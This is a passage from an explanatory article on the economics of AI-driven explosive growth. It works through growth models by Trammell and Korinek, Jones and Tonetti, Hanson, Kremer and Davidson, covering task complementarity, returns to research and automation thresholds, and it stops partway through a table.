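where eta measures how much people dislike putting off consumption. With interest at 50 percent, impatience at 2 percent and eta at 2, people choose a path on which their consumption grows by 24 percent a year. As machines improve, the interest rate rises without limit, and so does the growth of consumption that people choose. They can only have that consumption if output grows too. To stop the acceleration, eta would have to rise without limit as people got richer, and rise fast enough. That is possible, since nobody has observed savers at such incomes, but it is a much stronger condition than people merely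 becoming less thrifty.

Machines could replicate themselves without being able to do all the work. Suppose robots can mine, smelt and build more robots, but consumer services still need people. Trammell and Korinek show that the result depends on sigma in consumer goods production. If sigma is below 1, the robots multiply but consumption is still limited by scarce human work. If it is exactly 1, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the robots' growth rate and the labour share stays constant. With a capital share of one third and the number of robots growing by 30 percent a year, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek put little weight on this second result because it needs sigma to be exactly 1.

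### When land is the scarce factor

Machines need space, metals and energy. Trammell and Korinek call everything in fixed supply "land" and assume that it always earns the same share of income. Zeira's formula then applies again, with growth equal to the yearly improvement in technology divided by (1 − capital share). Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If land keeps 5 percent and machines earn the other 95 percent under full automation, technology that improves by 1 percent a year would produce steady growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when the capital share is a third. The growth rate would no longer climb for ever, as it did without land, but it would settle at more than ten times the rate with a capital share of a third. This result depends heavily on land's share. If land earned 20 percent of income, the same improvement in technology would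 produce growth of only 5 percent.

The assumption that land's share of income stays constant matters a lot. It amounts to setting sigma between land and everything else at 1. If land is a complement, it becomes a weak link, and its share of income rises as machines accumulate, just as the nurses' share did. The formula for the cap applies to land as well as to labour. If land earns 5 percent of income and sigma is 0.5, making everything else free and unlimited would multiply output by at most 20. With a sigma of 0.3, it would multiply output by at most 3.6. A small share of income today is therefore poor evidence that resources could never hold growth back.

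Trammell and Korinek accept that natural resources would eventually limit growth, but argue that this limit is far off. Sunlight delivers energy to the ground more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, so with enough energy there is no permanent shortage. They also note that, according to estimates, firms have difficulty replacing energy with other inputs over short periods but can do so considerably more easily over longer ones. This suggests that limited resources would slow a sudden boom more than a gradual one. It also suggests that resources have stayed cheap because people kept finding ways to use less of them, and under full automation that search would have to keep pace with much faster growth.

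Even some people who expect very fast growth think the limits will move to energy. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, but still expects bottlenecks after that, mostly physical ones. *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists physical bottlenecks among the questions that keep its conclusion tentative. The two centuries of past automation offer little help with these questions, because labour ran short before land did.

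### A switch that needs no breakthrough

Hanson argued in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that production could cross this threshold without any one day when someone invents a machine that can do anything. In his model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper. While capable machines are very expensive, nobody builds them, and wages rise along with output. When the rising wage meets the falling price of computers, machines begin to replace people at work that machines could already have done at a higher price.

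Trammell and Korinek, who credit Hanson with the idea, show that rising wages alone are enough to make firms buy robots. In their version, a robot that can do any job already exists and its price never falls. With a capital share of one third, firms start to buy robots when the ordinary equipment behind each worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs a million dollars and each worker has 125,000 dollars of equipment, growing by 2 percent a year. Equipment per worker would pass 500,000 dollars after 70 years, and firms would start to buy robots. If a robot cost ten million dollars, this would take about 186 years.

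The medical economy behaved the same way. Machines started doing nursing when their number reached 300, even though they had not become any better at it. So full automation can come from an ordinary rise in wages, and a forecaster who watched only for sudden improvements in what machines can do would miss it.

The argument requires the robot's price to hold steady while wages rise for long enough to reach it. If building robots took a lot of scarce human work, their price would rise with wages, and wages might never catch up. In Growiec's closed-economy model, wages level off, and no one would ever buy a robot nurse that cost more than that ceiling.

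Hanson also estimates how the switch would affect growth. In his example, labour has a weight of 25 percent in production, computers 2 percent and other capital 50 percent. The remaining 23 percent acts like a fixed factor, which is a more cautious assumption about resources than Trammell and Korinek's. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Before the switch, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards, computers take over labour's 25 percent, and output grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months. If jobs with a weight of 5 percent stayed human, output would still double every 27 months. The effect is this mild because Hanson sets sigma to 1, so no human job can act as a weak link.

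Hanson argued that such growth was plausible by projecting from long-run history. The median projection had the economy starting to double every one or two years around 2025, which hasn't happened. The 45 percent figure also depends almost entirely on the falling price of computers. If computers had stopped getting cheaper, his formula would give growth of 2.9 percent before the switch and 4.3 percent after it.

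## What changes when machines do the research?

The models of automated production take the improvement of machines as given. But machines improve because people do research, and if machines did that research too, the pace of improvement could change. It would not necessarily rise, because new ideas may be getting harder to find, for machines as well as people.

### How research turns into growth

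Economists usually describe research with one equation. Trammell and Korinek apply it to the whole economy, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies it to AI software:

new ideas per year = c × (research effort)^lambda × (technology)^(1 − beta)

Here c is a constant and technology measures how productive people and machines are. Lambda measures how well parallel effort adds up. If lambda is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas, because some of them repeat each other's work. Beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If beta is 0, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If beta is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. Above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research has already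 used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicate text from the data that models learn from.

Dividing both sides by technology gives its growth rate:

growth of technology = c × (research effort)^lambda / (technology)^beta

Growth is steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction rise at the same rate. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at lambda × n and the bottom at beta × the growth of technology. Setting the two equal gives

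growth of technology = (lambda / beta) × n = r × n

The returns to research, r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. The standard estimate for the American economy is about 0.32, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* takes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). At that value, doubling technology takes almost nine times as much cumulative research. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year.

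That is close to the actual growth of American productivity, but the match doesn't test the theory, because r is estimated by dividing productivity growth by the growth of research effort. The research workforce can't outgrow the population forever, and if it grew by only 1 percent a year, technology would, by the formula, eventually grow by about 0.3 percent a year.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

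Constant percentage progress has tended to need increasing amounts of research. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues calculate that maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An essay from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviews the debate that followed and finds considerable agreement on the data.

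The explanation is less settled. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar pattern, in which research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker changed little. But patents per research dollar rose. In the late 1970s a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.8 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth didn't weaken either, but growth from sources other than patents fell.

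Patents are only some of the ideas in an economy, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, so other kinds of ideas could be scarcer even if patents come easily. If they are right, though, the 0.32 reflects both the productivity of research and something outside research that holds growth back. Research may be more productive than it looks, and machine researchers wouldn't necessarily remove the outside constraint.

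A second ambiguity is that the data determine only the ratio of lambda to beta. Trammell and Korinek point out that both might be close to zero. In that case, ideas hardly get harder to find, but extra researchers hardly help, perhaps because experiments have to be done one after another. That would limit how fast the economy can grow. This version fits the same history as the usual one, but it implies a very different forecast for an economy with billions of machine researchers.

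### What machine researchers would add

Aghion and colleagues note that technology has already taken over or sped up research tasks such as typing, obtaining data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. In their model, where research tasks are complements, a single round of further automation raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the scarce input.

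Continuing automation raises growth. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human research tasks every year and sigma is 0.5. If the number of researchers stays constant, they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and their effective effort grows by 2 percent a year. With r at 0.32, this adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. So research automation may well have been going on all along, helping to keep growth from slowing.

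Once machines can do all the research, better technology leads to more research effort, which leads to better technology. This happens because better technology raises output, and higher output produces more machines. This feedback has been missing while people do the research, because in rich countries higher output doesn't produce more people.

The loop can run in two ways. With the stock of chips fixed, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Or the number of machines can grow with the economy's output, which itself doubles when technology doubles. Either way research effort rises in step with technology, and the growth equation becomes

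growth of technology = constant × (technology)^(lambda − beta)

The outcome now depends on which of the two exponents is larger, or equivalently, whether r is above or below 1. In the table, lambda is set to 1 and the first doubling of technology after full automation is assumed to take one year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
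| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r at a third, progress slows but never stops. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years, which is hyperbolic growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the same dividing line for AI software with other inputs fixed. Automating all research is therefore not enough for an explosion. At the economy-wide estimate of r, 0.32, it would not even keep growth steady in a country whose population had stopped growing.

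The infinity should not be taken literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* builds on a model whose developers treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), endless acceleration results from using simple powers in the equation. In a real process, the growth rate would at first level off at a high value, because each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build. Later, the technology would approach the best that is possible. The equation is useful for judging whether growth initially speeds up, but of little use for predicting where it ends.

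Even the fading case could start with a boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human ones. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. If research effort kept doubling at that pace, an r of 0.32 would eventually have technology doubling about every 31 months, which is explosive growth. That pace couldn't last, because information-processing equipment takes nearly 2 percent of American GDP, and spending on it could double fewer than six times before it equaled all of GDP. After that, faster progress would depend on cheaper chips.

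### Singularities and what might prevent them

Aghion and colleagues use "singularity" for models in which growth explodes. In one of their examples, automating production alone makes growth accelerate, but output stays finite at every date. In another, research is automated while people still make all the goods, and incomes become infinite in finite time if beta is below 1. With their lambda of 1, this condition is the same as r above 1.

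A third example produces a singularity with only half of production tasks and half of research tasks automated. It sets sigma to 1 instead of below 1, so no human task can be a weak link. The published proof had a mistake, which Trammell found and repaired. But the example also sets beta at only 0.5. With r at 0.32, machines would have to do about three quarters of the tasks in both production and research for a singularity.

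Their last example is closest to what futurists describe, an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical tasks are essential, unlimited intelligence directly raises output only modestly. Output explodes only if the AI can also work out how to do physical tasks far better.

Aghion and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own examples. AI may be better at finding ideas, they write, but it can't change which ideas are there to be found, so if good ones are running out, machines will face the same shortage. One cause of the rising difficulty might go away, though. Human scientists spend ever longer learning what their predecessors knew, and an AI could absorb much more of it.

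Another objection is that some steps are hard to improve, whoever does them. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of power plants. Research has hard-to-improve steps too. Suppose a new drug takes five years of thought and five years of trials, because doctors need that long to see whether patients stay well. An AI that did the thinking instantly would only double the pace, and having robots run the trials wouldn't shorten them. So full automation, as this debate defines it, can still leave research with weak links.

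Incentives could also hold back growth. A firm pays for research because it can profit from an invention until someone makes a better one. In a variant of the model by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. As the first step speeds up, inventions go out of date sooner, the reward for the human step falls toward zero, and growth tapers off. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that, under some conditions, a little automation pushes firms toward more radical inventions and a lot pushes them back toward small improvements, although the faster flow of inventions can still raise growth. Incentives are a weaker barrier than the physical ones because governments and foundations also pay for research, and they don't need to profit from it.

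### Why automating research alone is the more uncertain case

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone has more ambiguous effects than automating production alone. It is more likely to raise long-run growth only moderately. If r is a third and population grows by 1 percent a year, for example, long-run technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. But it is also more likely to produce an outcome more extreme than any of their results for production. Both outcomes are possible because r is unknown.

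They give several reasons why r could be higher for machines than it has been for people:

- A lab can add researchers only one brain at a time, and brains exchange information slowly. Computing power can go into one larger, better connected system, which would raise lambda.
- A large model might hold more existing ideas in mind at once and see more ways to combine them, which would lower beta.
- As research has taken in a larger part of the workforce, the average ability of researchers has fallen. Every copy of an AI can be a copy of the best one. Ekerdt and Wu, whom they cite, put r at about 0.6 after correcting for this.
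- Some fields have done far better than the economy as a whole. In semiconductors r comes out at about 5, if chip research owed nothing to progress elsewhere, and there are estimates above 1 for AI software.

A correction from 0.32 to 0.6 still leaves r below 1, so the case for an explosion rests mainly on the other three. The first two of those are guesses about systems that don't exist yet. The third is based on numbers, but a high return in one field may depend on borrowed ideas or on inputs that nobody counted. Trammell and Korinek also note that some knowledge comes only from using things, which counts against an explosion. If better AI needs data about how people do their jobs, even a huge number of AI researchers as able as Einstein would have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it.

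### An older feedback

In the past, new ideas did lead to more researchers. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models a world in which nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. A better plough feeds more people, the population grows until incomes fall back to where they were, and the larger population contains more potential inventors. The growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to the number of people.

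The first link has some separate support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with better technology and land had denser populations, but not noticeably richer ones.

Kremer tested the whole loop on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before farming, by 0.04 percent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, by 0.07 percent from then to 1600, and by 2 percent in the 1960s. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

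He also found a natural experiment. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size, with the Old World the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The odds of getting that order by chance are 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

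In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. The curve failed because higher output stopped leading to more inventors. In Kremer's account, technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose, and richer parents had fewer children.

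Trammell and Korinek call steady growth a recent anomaly in this longer history. On Kremer's figures, income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent by its end. If the feedback between output and ideas drove that acceleration, machine researchers and workers would restore that feedback.

### Doubts about the long record

The ancient figures are partly guesses, and the different sources are less independent than they look. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, took his population figures from Kremer and used assumptions to fill in incomes before 1820. The economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed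 over human history* (2023). When these series agree, it is often because they are based on the same guess. Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found, and that three other population series show it too.

The acceleration was also uneven. In Kremer's table, world population more than tripled in the thousand years before the year 1 but grew by only about 56 percent in the next thousand.

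The Industrial Revolution could be the steep part of one continuous growth curve, and the usual reference for a roughly hyperbolic fit is David Roodman's work from 2020. Hanson instead sees a few long eras of steady growth, in foraging, farming and industry, with abrupt jumps between them. Kremer's tests don't settle the question, because they show no break around 1800 when he uses all his data but can show one when he leaves out the years after 1960. Other economists think institutions matter more, and on that view adding more minds, human or artificial, wouldn't be enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives these alternatives some weight but still finds the population account persuasive. Whatever the cause, the growth rate clearly rose with industrialisation, so a rate of 2 percent isn't guaranteed to be permanent.

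### How closely would machines repeat the old loop?

Even if Kremer is right, the historical loop was stronger than the one that automating research alone would create. If land earned a third of output, his upper estimate, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually fed 3 percent more people, so growth could accelerate as long as r was above one third. When only research is automated, a 1 percent improvement adds just 1 percent to research effort, so r has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. Thousands of years of acceleration are therefore not evidence that r is high enough for automated research alone to make growth explode.

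The closer parallel is an economy in which machines do both the research and the production. The number of machines then grows with output, as population once did, and the condition is again that r exceeds land's share of income. That share is now below 5 percent, so even an r of 0.32 would easily meet the condition, as long as land and other resources didn't become a bottleneck.

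## Must automation be complete for growth to explode?

Economies will hand production and research over to machines gradually. For years or decades, machines would do some tasks in each field and people would do the rest. Growth might take off during that period or only after it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that it could take off early. In the simplest version of their model, growth explodes once AI does about 13 percent of the work that people do now.

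### How the feedback loops add up

The model has four sectors. One makes goods and services, and the others do research on AI software, on computer hardware, and on everything else ("general research"). In each sector, f is the share of today's human tasks that AI does. The number of AI workers depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently the software uses that computing. A 1 percent rise in any of these means 1 percent more AI workers.

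Suppose AI does a tenth of the human tasks in every sector, and the economy gains 1 percent more AI workers. Output rises by 0.1 percent once the stock of ordinary machines has caught up, and spending on chips rises with it. Research effort on software also rises by 0.1 percent, which improves software by r times 0.1 percent. Hardware works the same way, with its own r. General research raises productivity across the economy, and the extra output also pays for more ordinary machines, so the gain is r times 0.1 percent, divided by the labour share.

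All these gains lead to more AI workers, who start another round. Growth is hyperbolic when

f(output) + r × f(software) + r × f(hardware) + r × f(general research) / labour share > 1

If the sum is 0.8, 1 percent more AI workers lead to another 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on. The rounds shrink toward zero, adding up to 5 percent in total. If the sum is 1.2, each round is larger than the one before. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition in money terms in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. For growth to explode, a dollar spent on running AI has to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

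They put r at about 1 for software and 5 for hardware. For general research they use the familiar 0.32, which comes to 0.53 after dividing by the labour share. With AI doing 10 percent of human tasks in every sector, the sum is

0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.75

and growth is faster than before but steady. At 15 percent the sum is 1.13, and growth is hyperbolic. Now suppose that AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the human tasks elsewhere:

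0.05 + 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

This is also hyperbolic, and it is the case in which the paper's simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

| Where AI takes over human tasks | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

Hardware has the largest effect on these results. A task in hardware research adds five times as much to the sum as a task in production. The column's figure is about ten times, which better fits a comparison with general research. But if chip research borrowed from other fields and its true r were half as large, the threshold for automating all sectors equally would rise from 13 to 20 percent. With no hardware loop, it would be 40 percent.

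The software figure could be wrong in the other direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values would put the threshold for software alone between 53 and 83 percent.

According to the column, automating 8 percent of tasks, well below the threshold, is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to explode. So even in this model, going from 12 to 14 percent would change very little at first.

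### The assumption behind the low thresholds

The 13 percent figure requires sigma to equal 1. At that value, doubling the number of AI workers raises output by the same percentage whether there is one AI worker per person or a million, and no human task can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and trace the assumption to Zeira.

The 13 percent threshold for explosive growth comes from a model that builds on Zeira's, which predicted an acceleration that never came. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in American private business in 2023. If automating 13 percent were enough, it seems growth should have exploded long ago.

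However, the two percentages measure different things. Jones and Tonetti weight every task on their list equally and count automation by any machine, including combine harvesters and welding robots. Davidson and colleagues include only tasks that people still do today, so their f is zero before AI arrives, regardless of how much work earlier machines took over. When sigma is 1, a task's importance is proportional to what employers pay for it.

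A rough conversion is possible if the remaining human tasks all cost about the same. In 2023, people did 19 percent of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list. If AI took over 13 percent of those, the automated share would rise from 81 to about 83.5 percent.

The same conversion lets us test the rule on the past. Between 1950 and 2023, machines took over 72 percent of the tasks people were still doing in 1950. An economist who applied the 13 percent rule in 1950 would have expected automation to reach the threshold around 1958.

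This is not a fair test of the model in one respect, because a tractor is not an AI worker. Better software doesn't increase the number of tractors, and looms don't design chips. Suppose the software and hardware loops were missing in 1950, and only production and general research fed back into growth. The threshold would then have been about 65 percent. If research had been automated as fast as production, the American economy would have passed that threshold around 2010, but growth did not explode then either.

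So the old objection to Zeira's model also applies to the new one. A threshold worked out with sigma at 1 deserves little trust, though the objection doesn't rule out an explosion caused by AI. Davidson and colleagues don't rely heavily on this threshold. They call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI and give a separate argument for the case where tasks are complements.

### What happens when tasks are complements

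If sigma is below 1 and the automated share of tasks stays fixed below 100 percent, growth can't explode. As the number of AI workers grows, the tasks they do become cheaper, and each additional AI worker adds less. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

In terms of the formula, the weight of AI in each sector no longer equals f. It is AI's share of what the sector spends on AI and human work together, and that share falls as AI workers multiply. Take sigma at 0.5, with AI doing half of the human tasks in every sector:

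| AI workers per human worker | AI's weight | Sum of the loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.07 |

The economy starts far above the threshold, but the boom brings about its own end. By the time there are seven AI workers for every person, the economy has dropped below the threshold, although AI still does exactly as many kinds of task as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same weakening in AI research, where human labour, data or computing power could run short.

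Davidson and colleagues reply that the automated share need not stay fixed. AI workers might become capable of new tasks while their numbers grow, and the bottleneck would then shrink as fast as it tightened. The condition for this is

yearly shrinkage of the human-only share ≥ (1 − sigma) × yearly growth of AI workers per human worker

where the human-only share is the fraction of tasks that AI still can't do.

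With sigma at 0.5, the same reasoning applies as in the example by Aghion and colleagues, where each halving of the human tasks roughly quadrupled output per worker. If the number of AI workers quadruples while the human-only share halves, the AI and human sides of the economy both grow fourfold, and neither limits the other. The loops then work almost as well as if AI did everything.

According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Suppose the number of AI workers per person grew at that rate:

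- With sigma at 0.5, the human-only share would have to halve every 14 months.
- With sigma at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, it would have to halve every 10 months. Less than 2 percent of today's human tasks would be left after five years.

Between 1950 and 2023, machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so the human share halved about every 41 years. That is about fifty times slower than explosive growth would require. Better software would raise the required speed further, since it also adds AI workers.

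Rapid growth in the number of AI workers therefore makes the condition harder to meet. Adding copies of a system that can't run an experiment only makes the people who can run one scarcer relative to the AI workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar result for AI research, where progress slows if the share of the work that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

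Growth could still explode if the condition were not fully met. If the human-only share shrank at half the required speed, the work the economy could do would eventually grow about half as fast as the number of AI workers. That would weaken the loops, but the sum could still be above 1 if they were strong enough to begin with. At a fiftieth of the required speed, the sum would not be above 1, even with r at 5 for hardware.

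The condition implies that growth can begin to explode while people still do many tasks, but it can continue to explode only if machines keep taking over those tasks. On a path to a singularity, the number of AI workers per person grows without limit, so the human-only share of tasks must fall toward zero.

The argument gives no reason to expect automation to be fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks. The paper shows only that sufficiently fast automation would overcome them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches the same view and calls the evidence for it indirect.

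### A human share that approaches zero but never reaches it

Jones and Tonetti's model of the future also explains the speed of automation. Firms use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so automation speeds up when machines improve faster or wages rise faster. In the intermediate one of their three cases, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because machines can't do the last task.

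How fast the human share shrinks depends on how quickly the remaining tasks get harder for machines. Jones and Tonetti describe this with a parameter, mu, which they set at 3.46. At that value, each time the human share halves, machines face tasks at which they are about eleven times worse relative to people than they were at the previous frontier. To automate those tasks, machines must become eleven times better relative to people, eleven times cheaper relative to wages, or some combination of the two. At the historical pace, this takes roughly forty years.

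Whether growth explodes in this case depends on a number they call Phi, which measures increasing returns. Suppose total output rises by 1 percent and spending on research rises with it. Phi is the percentage by which the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person, after firms have bought more machines and automated more tasks. It plays the same part as the sum of the loops above, and it equals

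Phi = r × (theta for people + capital share / labour share × theta for machines)

Theta is the percentage by which people or machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business are 0.5 for people and 4.13 for machines. With r at a third and the capital share settling at a little over 36 percent,

Phi = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ≈ 0.95

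Above 1, growth explodes even if the population stands still. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Phi × population growth / (1 − Phi)

With a population growing by 1 percent a year, this is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19 percent a year. The paper's middle case, based on the history of ordinary American business, thus leads to growth almost ten times faster than today's, despite a title about weak links taming the growth explosion. The weak links mainly delay the faster growth, which starts at 2 percent and takes a very long time to get anywhere near 19.

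In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Phi is then 2.06, and growth explodes even though some work still requires people at every date before then.

The 19 percent figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because a Phi so close to 1 makes it extremely sensitive. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9 percent. The capital share is also in doubt. Jones and Tonetti's own formula for it is

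long-run capital share = 1 / (mu × (1 − sigma))

With the paper's values of 3.46 and 0.3, this gives a capital share of 41 percent, not the 36 percent the paper uses. A sigma of 0.2 would give 36 percent. A capital share of 41 percent would raise Phi to about 1.13, above the threshold for explosive growth. The paper is preliminary, and a later version may resolve the discrepancy.

They also give a shortcut that links Phi to historical data:

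Phi ≈ (improvement of workers + automation rate / (1 − sigma)) / growth of total output

For private business, Phi is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 0.98. If the automation rate had been 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.7, Phi would have been above 1. If the rate had been 0.85 percent, Phi would have been about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent a year. The automation rate comes from ChatGPT's estimates, which are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

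A deeper problem is that Jones and Tonetti chose mu to fit the tasks that machines took over between 1950 and 2023, but the outcome depends on the tasks that machines haven't taken over yet. Those could get harder more quickly or more slowly than the earlier ones did.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, shows how much the shape of this tail matters. It models machines that get better at tasks by collecting data as they work. As long as tasks are complements and data has diminishing returns, machines can eventually do any given task, but full automation is never reached in finite time. The human share shrinks slowly, following a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, it might not halve again until year 40, and then not until year 80.

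A steadily growing population of AI workers would eventually outpace automation of that kind. In both models the human share approaches zero but never reaches it, so we can't tell from that alone whether growth explodes.

### A long boom without a singularity

Explosive growth doesn't require a singularity. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, makes this point with a simulation. It uses a model that Davidson published in 2023, in which larger training runs let AI do more and more tasks until it can do them all. The post permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can do and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

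| Ceiling on automated tasks | Peak growth of world output (% a year) | Years of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | no end |
| 99% | 81 | 63 |
| 90% | 60 | 34 |
| 80% | 44 | 14 |
| 60% | 23 | 10 |
| 40% | 12 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | none |

If less than 100 percent of tasks can be automated, the tasks left to humans eventually slow the economy to the pace of its slowest task. But even with a ceiling of 60 percent, the economy can first have a decade of faster growth than any large economy has ever had.

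The post also includes a version with no ceiling, in which some tasks need far more computing power to automate. If half of all tasks need up to a billion times more, growth passes 10 percent a year about 41 years before automation is complete and peaks at 37 percent. In some of these runs, growth peaks before the last task is automated.

These figures come from a model built before most of the evidence on AI agents existed, and they are only as reliable as its assumption that AI will take over tasks quickly as training runs grow. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. It agrees with the ceilings on output calculated earlier from Jones and Tonetti's figures, which also allowed a boom followed by a near standstill. In both cases the boom comes from automating many tasks in a short time. Automating the same tasks over two centuries would produce growth at the ordinary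 historical rate.

### Where the threshold lies

A fixed level of automation, such as Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent, makes sense as a threshold only if sigma is 1 or more. The evidence, including the failure of Zeira's prediction, suggests that sigma is below 1. If so, automating any percentage of tasks short of 100 does not guarantee explosive growth. An economy that has automated 95 percent of its tasks could be about to stall, while one at 60 percent could be speeding up because the share of tasks left to humans is halving every year.

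Whether growth explodes depends mostly on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks compared with the growth of machine labour, and on whether that share can keep shrinking. If some essential tasks always required humans, even just 3 percent of all tasks, a singularity would be impossible, but the economy could still boom for a long time before reaching that limit.

It also narrows the disagreement between Jones and his critics. Bayesian Investor's forecast is much faster than Jones's, but he thinks Jones's model would match it if he put in his own assumptions. He disputes the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti base on seventy years in which each machine did one kind of job. He expects general-purpose AI and robots to break that trend.

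## Could automating AI research alone be enough?

In the four-sector model, automating software research by itself set off an explosion only if the automation was nearly complete. Yet software is also where a feedback loop could turn fastest. A better chip has to wait for a factory, whereas a company can put better AI to work on its own research almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

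The loop needs no new hardware, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The AI workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day and that an AI needs about half a million for a day of research, which works out to 20 million researchers. That figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

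A workforce of that size would make rapid progress at first, but even with full automation, progress would keep speeding up only if r were above 1.

### Capability and efficiency

Most models of the loop measure AI research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

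Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all (f, counting only those tasks). Efficiency is research output per unit of compute (computing power) on the tasks AI can already do. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because one excellent result is equivalent to several adequate ones in the model. In the model, tasks are also complements, and the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed.

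Suppose a lab has 100 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 300 more on any task within the AI's abilities. The table shows the lab's total research, measured in human researchers, calculated using Tadepalli's formula with sigma at 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips do the work of 300 | Chips do the work of 3,000 | Unlimited AI work |
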